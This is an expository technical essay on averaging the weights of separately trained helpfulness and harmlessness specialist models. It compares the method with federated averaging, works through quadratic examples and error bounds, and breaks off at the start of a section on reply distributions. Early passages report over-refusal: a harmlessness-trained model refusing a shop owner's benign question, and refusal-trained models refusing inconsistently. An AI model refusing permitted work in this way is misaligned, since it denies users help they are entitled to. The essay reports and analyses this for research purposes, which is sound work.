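# Does averaging separately trained value specialists give a coherent aligned model?

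## Value specialists, weight averaging and federated averaging

A language model is a neural network that stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn a prompt into a reply. Developers usually want those weights to serve several values, chiefly helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One way to do this is to train a separate copy of the same starting model for each value, then average the copies' weights number by number. Each copy is a value specialist, and the result is a merged model. Federated learning, in which many phones or hospitals train one model together without pooling their data, has used the same averaging step for longer. Researchers in that field have spent a decade working out how much the averaged model differs from the one joint training would have produced, and their results are also relevant to merging value specialists.

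The difficulty shows up on borderline requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example, credited to OpenAI, in which the owner of a small shop asks which common shoplifting methods to look out for. A helpfulness specialist answers in full, explaining how each method works. A harmlessness specialist, trained largely on people's attempts to provoke a model into misbehaving, refuses. Cui and colleagues count that refusal as an error called over-refusal, which means declining to help when a safe answer exists. But the full answer also carries a risk, since a would-be thief could send the same request.

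Averaging weights is different from averaging replies, so it's unclear what the average of these two models would do. One good outcome would be a "safe completion", which gives general guidance and withholds operational detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that points to alternatives. For the shop owner, a safe completion might list what staff should watch for, without instructions for defeating a security tag. A merged model might reply this way. It might also answer in full when the question is worded one way and refuse when it is worded another, so that it looks moderate over many prompts while no single reply is. Models can behave like this without any merging. The paper shows OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, complying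 fully with one technical question about pyrotechnics and flatly refusing a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

The two specialists in the shop example are only slightly exaggerated. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained preference models, which score replies by how much people would like them, on helpfulness data alone or on harmlessness data alone. Each model did significantly worse than chance on the other kind of data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) ran a similar experiment with small models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. Their harmlessness-only models picked the right reply on 98.67% of one set of test items where refusing was right, but on only 5.76% of the companion items where answering was right. These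 models score replies rather than write them, so the figures show which replies each kind of data teaches a model to prefer. A chat model trained on the same data might not be quite as extreme. Still, refusal is easy to learn. Bai and colleagues point out that a model can probably score very well on hostile prompts just by recognising them and saying it can't answer.

### Training a specialist

Both common ways of training a specialist begin with comparisons, in which people see two replies to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Bai and colleagues collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer can train a specialist by using only one set. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to make the model give harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which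 the model is then trained to avoid.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three phases, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set them out. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good demonstrations. Next, a reward model $r(x,y)$ learns to predict the comparisons, on the assumption (known as the Bradley–Terry model) that people prefer reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

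$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The subtracted term is the reference penalty. It grows as the model's distribution over replies moves away from that of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the start of the process, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model can shift to replies on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. A reference model used this way is called an anchor. Two specialists can share an anchor, which is often also the model they start from. The penalty directly limits how far the replies move, but it limits changes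 to the weights only indirectly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues turn that formula around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The normalising constant, which nobody can afford to compute, depends on the prompt alone and so cancels between the two replies. What remains is an ordinary classification loss. Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss is then

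$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Training raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, with each probability measured against the reference model's.

A developer can instead train one model on a weighted sum of the objectives, $L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$, whose minimiser is the joint optimum for those $w_i$. Bai and colleagues tried such sums on preference models and found that large models lost little accuracy. Raising the weight on harmlessness tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter model. But jointly trained models can also fall short of specialists. In Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments, models trained on both kinds of data kept only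 about 62% of the correct judgements that at least one specialist had made on harmlessness tasks, and 57% on helpfulness tasks. A merged model that falls short of its specialists may therefore do no worse than a jointly trained one.

### Task vectors and weighted averages

Suppose that training starts from weights $\theta_0$ and that specialist $t$ ends at $\theta_t$. The difference $\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_0$ is its task vector, a term from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They add task vectors back to the starting model,

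$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_t \tau_t,$$

and choose the scaling coefficient $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out data.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train helpful, honest and harmless specialists and write the simplest merged model as the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\theta_i$. If the coefficients sum to one, this is a weighted average, and it is equivalent to adding the weighted differences $\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0$ to the base model. It equals $\theta_0+\sum_i w_i\tau_i$ because the $w_i\theta_0$ terms sum to $\theta_0$.

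Much of the appeal is that developers can choose the coefficients $w_i$ after training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one specialist per reward from a shared starting point, then try different coefficients and keep the mixture that does best on validation samples. This takes one training run per reward, however many mixtures the developer later tries, whereas joint training would need a new run for every setting of the coefficients.

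Averaging works best when the models share a starting point. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the Google paper that introduced federated averaging. They trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, giving each network a separate sample of 600 images. Averaging two networks that began from different random weights gave a bad model, but when both began from the same random weights, their equal-weight average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. A network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so two networks trained independently will generally have similar features in different places, and averaging them blends unrelated features. Fine-tuning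 from a common checkpoint preserves the ordering.

Task vectors can combine surprisingly well when the models share a starting point. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from image classifiers, and the merged models kept an average of 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. When they combined all eight tasks, the best merged model kept 91.2%. But those tasks don't compete much. One was to recognise makes of car and another to read handwritten digits, and the right label for a picture of a digit is never a make of car. The two value specialists give opposite answers to the same question from the shop owner, so the image results are weak evidence about values.

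### The federated averaging loop

In federated learning a server coordinates a set of clients, such as phones, each with data that stay on the device. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, works like this:

1. The server sends the current weights $\theta$ to the clients taking part in the round.
2. Each client $k$ sets its own copy $\theta_k$ to $\theta$ and takes a number of local steps, $\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k-\eta\, g_k(\theta_k)$. Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the client's own loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and $\eta$ is the local step size.
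3. Each client sends its copy back.
4. The server replaces $\theta$ with the average $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\theta_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds and $n$ the total over the clients.
5. The next round begins from the new $\theta$.

With a single full-gradient local step, federated averaging is ordinary joint training. Every client computes its gradient at the same point, so averaging the updated copies gives the same result as one gradient step on the weighted sum of losses. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps because communication is slow and the burden of computing on the phone is negligible, and they report needing 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds. After the first step, however, each client computes gradients at a different point and moves toward its own optimum. This movement, known as client drift, can pull the average away from the joint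 optimum.

A later formulation, *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020), gives the server its own step size. The server's new weights are its old weights plus the step size times the average change in the clients' weights. With equal weighting and a step size of one, this gives the plain average of the clients' weights. A smaller step stops short of that average, and a larger one goes past it.

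### One round of FedAvg is task arithmetic

This outer step size makes the match with task vectors exact. Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024) compare the two procedures in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*. With $T$ objectives, equal weighting and outer step size $\alpha$, the lines correspond as follows.

| | One round of FedAvg | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | every client copies $\theta_0$ | every specialist begins at $\theta_0$ |
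| Local training | client $t$ takes its local steps on $L_t$ and reaches $\theta_t$ | specialist $t$ fine-tunes on $L_t$ and reaches $\theta_t$ |
| Movement | client update $\theta_t-\theta_0$ | task vector $\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_0$ |
| Combination | $\theta_0+\frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_t(\theta_t-\theta_0)$ | $\theta_0+\lambda\sum_t\tau_t$ |

The two formulas in the bottom row are identical when $\alpha=\lambda T$, that is, when the outer step size equals the scaling coefficient times the number of tasks.

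With one helpfulness specialist and one harmlessness specialist, $T=2$. Setting the scaling coefficient $\lambda$ to one half gives an outer step size of 1, and the merged model is the midpoint between the two specialists. Adding both task vectors at full strength, with $\lambda=1$, gives an outer step size of 2, so the merged model is twice as far from the starting model as the midpoint is. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on held-out data is therefore tuning the server's step size.

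Tao and colleagues derive the identity for stochastic gradient descent, but it depends only on each copy's starting and final weights, so it also holds for specialists trained by reinforcement learning or with any other optimiser. FedAvg's error bounds, including the one for a single round, do not automatically carry over, because they assume particular kinds of local step and objective.

### What carries over to values, and what doesn't

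Value merging and FedAvg both start from a common model, train copies on separate objectives and average the results. FedAvg then restarts every client from the average and repeats the process, so later rounds can correct some of the errors introduced by an early average. Task arithmetic averages only once, after each specialist has finished fine-tuning. McMahan and colleagues call this extreme case "one-shot averaging" and cite earlier work showing that, for convex (bowl-shaped) objectives, the average can in the worst case be no better than a model trained on one client alone, even when all clients draw on the same kind of data. A developer could, however, restart the specialists from the merged model and repeat the cycle.

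Value specialists differ more deeply from the clients in the original federated setting because they disagree about what a good reply is. People type different things on different phones, but every phone uses the same loss for predicting the next word. If privacy and bandwidth allowed, one could pool the data and train on all of it, and each client's weight would follow from its number of examples. Pooling the specialists' data may just put opposite labels on the same sort of request, and the number of comparisons each team happened to collect is no reason to favour its value. Somebody has to choose the weights and judge that a weighted sum is the right target. Privacy usually isn't the obstacle either. A developer who holds both datasets could train on them jointly, and so needs some other reason to average, such as the freedom to choose the mixture after training.

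Value specialists and federated clients are nearly the same mathematically. Two specialists trained with DPO minimise the same loss formula on different comparisons, just as federated clients minimise the same loss formula on different data. McMahan and colleagues also allow a client's objective to be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall one. The mathematics of federated averaging can therefore apply to specialists wherever its assumptions about the objectives hold. The result needs a different interpretation, though, because distance from the joint optimum is plainly an error when training across phones, but with values it is an error only for someone who accepts the weighted sum that defines that optimum.

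### When a compromise is coherent

Half of the standard for judging a merged model is Pareto dominance, a concept from economics. A model is Pareto-dominated when another does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Rame and colleagues aim for the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model dominates. They sensibly add that nobody knows the true front of a large network, so a merged model has to be compared with models that the same training procedure could reach.

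A model can be undominated without being good. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, notes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. Yet no other model would dominate this assistant if all of them were even slightly less harmless.

The other half of the standard is the exchange rate, which is how much of one value a model gives up for a unit of another in a given kind of situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merged model gives up three units of helpfulness for each unit of harm it avoids on shoplifting questions, but only one on questions about medicines. If it allowed one more unit of harm on shoplifting and avoided one more on medicines, total harm would stay the same and helpfulness would rise by two units. Anyone who values helpfulness at all would prefer the resulting model. Uneven exchange rates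 therefore mean that a better model exists in principle, but training may be unable to reach it. The exchange rate needs its own test because a merged model can be undominated among all the candidates anyone has trained and still have uneven rates.

A coherent compromise is a merged model that is not Pareto-dominated and that trades the values at the same exchange rate across situations. With a constant exchange rate, a model should still refuse more readily when the possible harm is greater, because refusing then avoids more possible harm for the same loss of helpfulness.

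Exchange rates are hard to measure directly, but one recent benchmark addresses part of the problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each of which poses the same underlying task with benign, ambiguous and malicious intent. The paper compares a model's average safety over all prompts with the share of sets in which it stayed safe on all three versions. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 stayed safe across whole sets more often. An average over unrelated prompts would not have shown this difference. The measure covers only the safety side of the trade-off, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the paper also reports helpfulness.

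## One round of averaging, worked out on simple objectives

In a model with two weights and quadratic losses, a few lines of algebra are enough to find the joint optimum and check how far the average falls short of it. Nobody can do this for a network with billions of weights. The quadratic case is still relevant because any smooth loss is close to a quadratic within a small enough region. Rame and colleagues justify their own theory this way, arguing that fine-tuned weights stay near one another. The argument weakens if the specialists' weights move far apart.

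### Two values and two weights

Let the model have weights $x$ and $y$, and let the losses be

$$L_{\text{help}}=\tfrac12\big[(x-1)^2+9(y-1)^2\big],\qquad L_{\text{harm}}=\tfrac12\big[9x^2+y^2\big].$$

Lower is better for both losses, so a low $L_{\text{harm}}$ means a harmless model. When fully trained, the helpfulness specialist is at $(1,1)$ and the harmlessness specialist is at $(0,0)$. The numbers 1 and 9 are curvatures. Moving away from the helpfulness optimum in $y$ raises the helpfulness loss nine times as much as moving the same distance in $x$, and the reverse is true for harmlessness.

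Suppose $x$ sets how fully the model answers requests for weapon-making instructions and $y$ sets how fully it answers questions like the shop owner's, where 0 is a refusal and 1 is a full answer. Real weights don't correspond to kinds of request this neatly. Helpfulness training raises both weights, and harmlessness training lowers both. But most of the possible helpfulness comes from answering the shop owner's question, and most of the possible harm comes from answering the weapons request, so a sensible compromise would keep $x$ low and $y$ high.

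The plain average is $(0.5,0.5)$. Its helpfulness loss is $\tfrac12(0.25+2.25)=1.25$, and its harmlessness loss is the same. This is a compromise between the specialists, each of which has a loss of 0 on its own value and 5 on the other. But a model at $(0.1,0.9)$ has a loss of only 0.45 on each value, so it Pareto-dominates the average by a wide margin.

Comparing the averaged model with its specialists would not reveal this. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) proves that, under a single quadratic loss, an averaged model never has a higher loss than its specialists have on average. The gain equals the spread of the specialists, with disagreement counting for more in directions where the loss curves sharply. On the equal-weight joint loss, $\tfrac12(L_{\text{help}}+L_{\text{harm}})$, each specialist scores 2.5 and the averaged model scores 1.25, so the gain is 1.25, exactly as the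 theorem predicts. Any bowl-shaped loss gives some gain, so an averaged model that beats its specialists' average score may still be far from the best available compromise.

### The joint optimum weights each specialist by curvature

At the joint optimum, the slope of the joint loss is zero in every direction. In $x$ this means $(x-1)+9x=0$, so $x=0.1$. In $y$ it means $9(y-1)+y=0$, so $y=0.9$. Each coordinate of the joint optimum is still an average of the specialists' positions, but weighted by curvature. The $x$ coordinate, for example, is $(1\cdot 1+9\cdot 0)/(1+9)$.

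The same calculation works for any number of weights and specialists. Let specialist $i$ have its optimum at $\theta_i$ and let $H_i$ be the matrix of its loss's curvatures, the Hessian. The gradient of $L_i$ is then $H_i(\theta-\theta_i)$. Setting the weighted sum of the gradients to zero gives

$$\theta^*=\Big(\sum_i w_iH_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i w_iH_i\,\theta_i ,$$

provided the summed matrix has an inverse. If all the $H_i$ are equal they cancel, which leaves the plain weighted average $\sum_i w_i\theta_i$.

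Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024) use this formula for federated clients in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, and Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) use it for merging image classifiers in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) derive it for two kinds of training data in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They describe each loss as pulling the shared model towards its own optimum with a force proportional to its curvature. In directions where one loss is flat, it exerts no pull, so joint training leaves the model at the other loss's optimum. Averaging moves the model by the same fraction in every direction, including the flat ones. As they point out, a specialist's data never constrained its weights in those flat directions, so averaging can bring in changes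 that did nothing for the value it was trained on.

Zangooei and colleagues also compared joint training with merging. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether replies meet criteria such as containing no hallucination. One specialist learned from single replies and the other from pairs. On single replies, the jointly trained model averaged 90.4 out of 100 over six criteria, against 86.6 for the best merges and 87.9 for the single-reply specialist. This result fits the formula but doesn't confirm it, since they did not measure the curvatures.

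Zangooei and colleagues also identify an advantage of averaging that the formula leaves out. Each specialist learns from a finite sample, so its weights contain random errors. When specialists are trained on separate data, these errors partly cancel in the average. The researchers use this to explain why merging gave better results than joint training for Prometheus 2, an earlier judge model. In the simple quadratic theory, every specialist sits exactly at its optimum, so there are no such errors to cancel.

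### No mixing coefficient reaches the joint optimum

A developer can also weight the two specialists unequally. If the helpfulness specialist has weight $a$ and the harmlessness specialist has weight $1-a$, the merged model is at $(a,a)$, with a helpfulness loss of $5(1-a)^2$ and a harmlessness loss of $5a^2$. Every mixture lies on the diagonal, so none reaches the joint optimum at $(0.1,0.9)$, where both losses are 0.45. Raising $a$ to 0.7 brings the helpfulness loss down to 0.45 but raises the harmlessness loss to 2.45.

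Changing the weights on the two values doesn't rescue the mixtures either. For losses like these, the undominated models are exactly the joint optima for some weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness. Those optima lie at

$$x=\frac{w}{9-8w},\qquad y=\frac{9w}{1+8w},$$

and the two coordinates are equal only when $w$ is 0 or 1. So every mixture strictly between the specialists is dominated. A developer who tunes $a$ on held-out data, however carefully, is choosing among dominated models.

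The formulas also show which weights the average implicitly uses. $x=0.5$ is the best value of $x$ only if the weight on helpfulness is 0.9, and $y=0.5$ is the best value of $y$ only if that weight is 0.1. In the story about requests, this amounts to weighting helpfulness nine times as heavily as harmlessness when someone asks about weapons and one-ninth as heavily when the shop owner asks about theft, which nobody would choose to do.

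The exchange rates are just as uneven. At the average, lowering $x$ slightly gives up one-ninth of a unit of helpfulness for each unit of harmlessness gained, while lowering $y$ gives up nine units. Because these rates differ by a factor of 81, lowering $x$ and raising $y$ can improve both values. Moving from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.4,0.6)$, for example, reduces both losses from 1.25 to 0.9. At the joint optimum, the rate is one for one for both $x$ and $y$, and no move can improve both values. The average in this example therefore fails both parts of the standard for a coherent compromise.

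### How much a single coefficient can lose

Rame and colleagues prove two results about this shortfall, Lemmas 2 and 3. They state both in terms of rewards, which here are losses with the sign reversed.

Lemma 2 assumes that each reward curves equally in all directions, though one reward may be sharper overall than another. The joint optimum is then exactly a weighted average of the specialists, with each specialist's coefficient proportional to the weight on its value times the curvature of its reward. The coefficients therefore differ from the weights on the values when the curvatures differ. If the harmlessness reward were four times as sharp as the helpfulness reward, a half-and-half average would be the joint optimum for weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. A developer who wanted equal weights would have to give the harmlessness specialist a coefficient of 0.8.

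Lemma 3 lets the curvature vary from one direction to another, for two rewards whose Hessians share the same axes. The proof first finds the ideal mixing coefficient in each direction separately, which for equal value weights is the helpfulness loss's share of the total curvature. In the example this is 0.1 for $x$ and 0.9 for $y$. The best single coefficient is a weighted mean of these ideals, and the shortfall depends on how widely they scatter around it:

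$$\text{shortfall}=\sum_j p_j\,(\hat a_j-\bar a)^2 .$$

Here $\hat a_j$ is the ideal coefficient in direction $j$, and $\bar a$ is the best single coefficient for all directions. The factor $p_j$ is half the joint loss's curvature in that direction times the squared distance between the specialists. In the example, each $p_j$ is 2.5 and each ideal coefficient is 0.4 from the mean, so the shortfall is $2\times2.5\times0.16=0.8$, the difference between 1.25 and 0.45.

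The lemma then bounds the scatter using a single number $M$, the curvature ratio. To find it, take the ratio of the two curvatures in each direction, larger over smaller, and keep the largest ratio. If each specialist does worse than the other on the other's value by the same amount $\Delta$, the bound is

$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2+M}\,\Delta .$$

A longer formula covers unequal amounts. In the example, $M=9$, $w=\tfrac12$ and $\Delta=5$, so the bound is $\tfrac{4}{25}\times5=0.8$. The example reaches this bound exactly, because its ideal coefficients, 0.1 and 0.9, are the most extreme that a curvature ratio of 9 allows, and both ends have equal importance. Averaging can't do worse relative to the joint optimum on any other pair of losses with the same $M$, the same $\Delta$ and equal weights.

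The effect of $M$ is easier to see when only the ratio changes, with the specialists fixed and $\Delta$ still at 5. The losses below are the same for both values.

| Curvature ratio $M$ | Loss of the average | Loss at the joint optimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 1.20 |

As $M$ grows, the average's loss stays the same, but the best possible compromise improves. When $M$ is 1, the two values conflict equally in both directions, and no model does better than the average. When $M$ is 100, each value depends almost entirely on a different weight, so one model could satisfy both nearly perfectly, but averaging doesn't produce it. A large shortfall is therefore a sign that the values were easier to reconcile than the merged model suggests.

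The bound is probably too crude to be much use in a real network. $M$ depends on the most extreme direction, and among billions of weights there may well be a direction in which one loss is nearly flat and the other isn't. Such a direction makes $M$ enormous even if the specialists barely differ along it, in which case the direction adds almost nothing to the shortfall. The sum over directions is a better guide, but it is much harder to compute.

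Rame and colleagues also suggest that the curvatures of more opposed rewards will differ more, which would make $M$ larger. This is a plausible guess about networks, but it doesn't follow from the lemma, because two losses can have identical curvatures even when their optima are far apart. In that case the average is exactly optimal.

### When the average is exact

If the two objectives have equal curvature, the weighted average of the specialists is the joint optimum for the same weights. If one Hessian is only a multiple of the other, some weighted average still gives the joint optimum exactly, but the coefficients need the adjustment described under Lemma 2.

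Lu and colleagues give an exact expression for the gap that doesn't require the Hessians to share axes. Let the $w_i$ sum to one, and let $\bar H$ and $\bar\theta$ be the weighted averages of the Hessians and of the specialists. With losses that include the factor of one half, as here, the gap is

$$\tfrac12\,c^{\top}\bar H^{-1}c,\qquad c=\sum_i w_i\,(H_i-\bar H)(\theta_i-\bar\theta).$$

The vector $c$ measures whether the specialists with unusual curvature also have unusual weights. In the example, $c=(-2,2)$ and the gap is again 0.8. The vector is zero if the curvatures are all the same or the specialists are all the same. It is also zero if the two kinds of deviation are uncorrelated, so errors from several specialists can cancel. Cancellation is less likely with two equally weighted specialists, because $c$ is then a quarter of $(H_1-H_2)(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, which is zero only if the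 two Hessians act identically on the vector that separates the specialists.

Patel and colleagues similarly bound the distance between the average and the joint optimum. Their bound is the typical distance from the specialists to the joint optimum, multiplied by the largest difference in curvature and divided by the smallest curvature. It is loose, allowing a distance of 7.2 in the example when the actual distance is 0.57. But because it is a product, it shows that averaging is safe if either the specialists' optima or their curvatures are close enough.

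They also apply this to linear regression, and the result is suggestive for values. A regression client's curvature depends only on its inputs, while its optimum depends on the rule that turns inputs into labels. Clients that see the same inputs therefore have equal curvature, and their average is exact even if they disagree completely about the labels. Averaging can introduce error only when clients differ in both their inputs and their labeling rules.

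By analogy, two value specialists should merge better if they train on the same prompts with different preferences than if they train on different prompts. Bai and colleagues' two datasets use different prompts. The analogy is loose, because a language model's curvature also depends on its own predictions and on which replies the data compare. Still, it gives developers who plan to merge a reason to collect human preferences for both values on the same prompts.

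### Averaging dilutes changes that don't conflict

The last row of the table points to a problem that has nothing to do with disagreement. Patel and colleagues isolate it with two clients whose losses depend on different weights:

$$L_1=\tfrac h2(x-x^*)^2,\qquad L_2=\tfrac h2(y-y^*)^2 .$$

A model at $(x^*,y^*)$ is perfect for both clients. Starting from $(0,0)$ and training fully, the first client reaches $(x^*,0)$ and the second reaches $(0,y^*)$. Their average is $(x^*/2,\,y^*/2)$, which halves each client's change because the other client didn't make it. With $T$ specialists, a change that only one makes shrinks to $1/T$ of its size. If only the harmlessness specialist has learned to recognise a dangerous request, the merged model gets only part of that change, even if helpfulness training has no effect on this ability.

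An outer step size of 2 fixes this in the example, because it adds both task vectors at full strength and takes the model straight to $(x^*,y^*)$. Lu and colleagues call the shrinkage "magnitude collapse" and measured its effect when merging eight image classifiers. One method they tested adds up the main directions of every task vector and multiplies the sum by a common factor, which would be 0.125 for a plain average. On the smallest of their three models, average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 82.2% as they raised the factor from 0.2 to 0.7, and then levelled off.

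Adding task vectors at full strength overshoots on changes that the specialists share. If both specialists learn the same chat format, adding both vectors applies that change twice. More generally, if $m$ of $T$ specialists make the same change and the rest make none, the average keeps $m/T$ of it, and an outer step size of $T/m$ restores it in full. No single coefficient is right for both shared and separate changes, so the value that works best on held-out data is a compromise.

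Jhunjhunwala, Wang and Joshi (2023), in *FedExP*, set the outer step size by a rule instead of a search. In terms of task vectors $\tau_i$ and their mean $\bar\tau$, it is

$$\max\left\{1,\;\frac{\sum_i\|\tau_i\|^2}{2T\,(\|\bar\tau\|^2+\epsilon)}\right\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The rule compares the lengths of the individual updates with the length of their mean. For eight identical task vectors it gives 1, so the average stays as it is. For eight equally long task vectors at right angles to one another it gives about 4, half of the 8 that would fully restore them. The factor of 2 in the denominator makes the rule cautious, and with only two perpendicular updates, as in Patel and colleagues' example, it gives no enlargement at all.

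Conflicting values cause a worse problem than caution. Two task vectors that point in opposite directions also have a short mean, so the formula gives a very large step, limited only by $\epsilon$. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues motivate the rule with models large enough that some model suits every client, even though the clients' updates differ. But no model suits two specialists that require opposite replies to the shop owner. The rule can't distinguish such conflicting changes from unrelated ones, and only the unrelated ones should be enlarged.

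Rescaling doesn't fix the curvature problem either. In the two-weight example, changing the outer step size moves the merged model along the line from the starting model through $(0.5,0.5)$. That line misses the joint optimum unless the starting model satisfies $x+y=1$. Methods that estimate curvature and use it during the merge address the problem directly.

### What the one-round error bound says

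The examples so far assume exact, fully trained specialists. Tao and colleagues take a bound from federated learning that also covers noisy, unfinished training, and apply it to task arithmetic. It concerns $T$ specialists that each take $K$ local steps at the same step size, followed by a plain average. The losses must be convex, which a language model's are not. Four numbers describe the problem:

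- $h$ is a limit on the curvature of every loss.
- $B$ is a limit on the distance from the starting model to the joint optimum.
- $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise in the gradients.
- $\zeta_*$ is the heterogeneity at the optimum, and $\zeta_*^2$ limits the average squared length of the specialists' gradients there.

Up to constant factors, the average's joint loss exceeds the minimum in the worst case by

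$$hB^2+\frac{(h\sigma^2B^4)^{1/3}}{K^{1/3}}+\frac{\sigma B}{\sqrt{TK}}+(h\zeta_*^2B^4)^{1/3}.$$

*A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020) proves that the error is no larger than this, and Patel and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which means that some problem of this kind has an error this large. The formula therefore describes the worst case, and a particular merge may do far better. For example, if every specialist had the same loss and trained without noise to its optimum, the average would have no error. Tao and colleagues overstate the lower bound by writing it as a minimum over all problems of this kind, which would mean that no merge could do better.

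Longer training shrinks the two terms that contain $K$, both of which come from noisy gradients. The $\sigma B/\sqrt{TK}$ term halves with four times as many steps, and the cube-root term halves with eight times as many. The other two terms don't contain $K$, so they stay the same however long the specialists train.

One of these, $hB^2$, comes from averaging only once, and would shrink to $hB^2/R$ over $R$ rounds. A loss whose curvature never exceeds $h$ is at most $hB^2/2$ above its minimum at a distance $B$ from it, so the untrained starting model already satisfies a bound of this size. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that one round of training and averaging will improve on the starting model.

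This term doesn't depend on conflict either. In Patel and colleagues' example of dilution, both clients share an optimum, so $\zeta_*$ is zero, yet the plain average still has an error of $hB^2/16$, where $B$ is the distance from $(0,0)$ to $(x^*,y^*)$. A larger outer step removes that error, but Patel and colleagues also construct problems with a shared optimum where no choice of step sizes gets the one-round error below the order of $hB^2$.

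The remaining term, $(h\zeta_*^2B^4)^{1/3}$, reflects conflict. At the joint optimum of the two-weight example, the helpfulness gradient is $(-0.9,-0.9)$ and the harmlessness gradient is $(0.9,0.9)$. They cancel, but each has a squared length of 1.62, so $\zeta_*$ is about 1.27. Tao and colleagues stress the damage this term does, but in a single round it exceeds $hB^2$ only when $\zeta_*$ is greater than $hB$. Ignoring constants, that would require the example's starting model to lie within about 0.14 of the joint optimum.

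Heterogeneity at the optimum is also a poor guide to how bad a particular average will be. If both losses in the example have a curvature of 5 in both directions, and the specialists are still at $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, the average is exactly the joint optimum. Yet the values conflict more, since the squared length of each gradient there is 12.5, nearly eight times as large as before. $\zeta_*$ doesn't capture the difference in curvature between the losses. Patel and colleagues similarly conclude that, for federated averaging in general, measures based on gradients alone can't explain when local training works, and that a measure of how much the clients' curvatures differ is also needed.

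The starting distance $B$ appears in every term. Halving it cuts $hB^2$ by 75% and the conflict term by about 60%. Tao and colleagues conclude that a good pretrained model can offset much of the harm from heterogeneity. For value merging, this favours starting the specialists from a model that already handles both values reasonably well, rather than a raw pretrained one.

The starting point can affect the average when a loss has a flat direction. In the dilution example, the first client's loss doesn't depend on $y$, so that client brings its starting value of $y$ to the average. The closer that value is to $y^*$, the closer the average is too. In the two-weight example, neither loss has a flat direction, so the fully trained specialists end up at $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ wherever they begin. Large networks have many nearly flat directions, and specialists usually stop well short of full convergence,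 so the merged model is likely to retain much of the starting model.

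## From averaged weights to averaged behaviour

In the quadratic examples, a merged model's quality depended on where its weights ended up. Users see only the model's replies, and an exact formula gives the best compromise between the specialists' replies, however complicated the network is. Averaging the weights approximates that formula under conditions that some merges meet and others badly violate.

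### The best model under a reference penalty

For a single prompt, to which a model gives reply $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, the RLHF objective is

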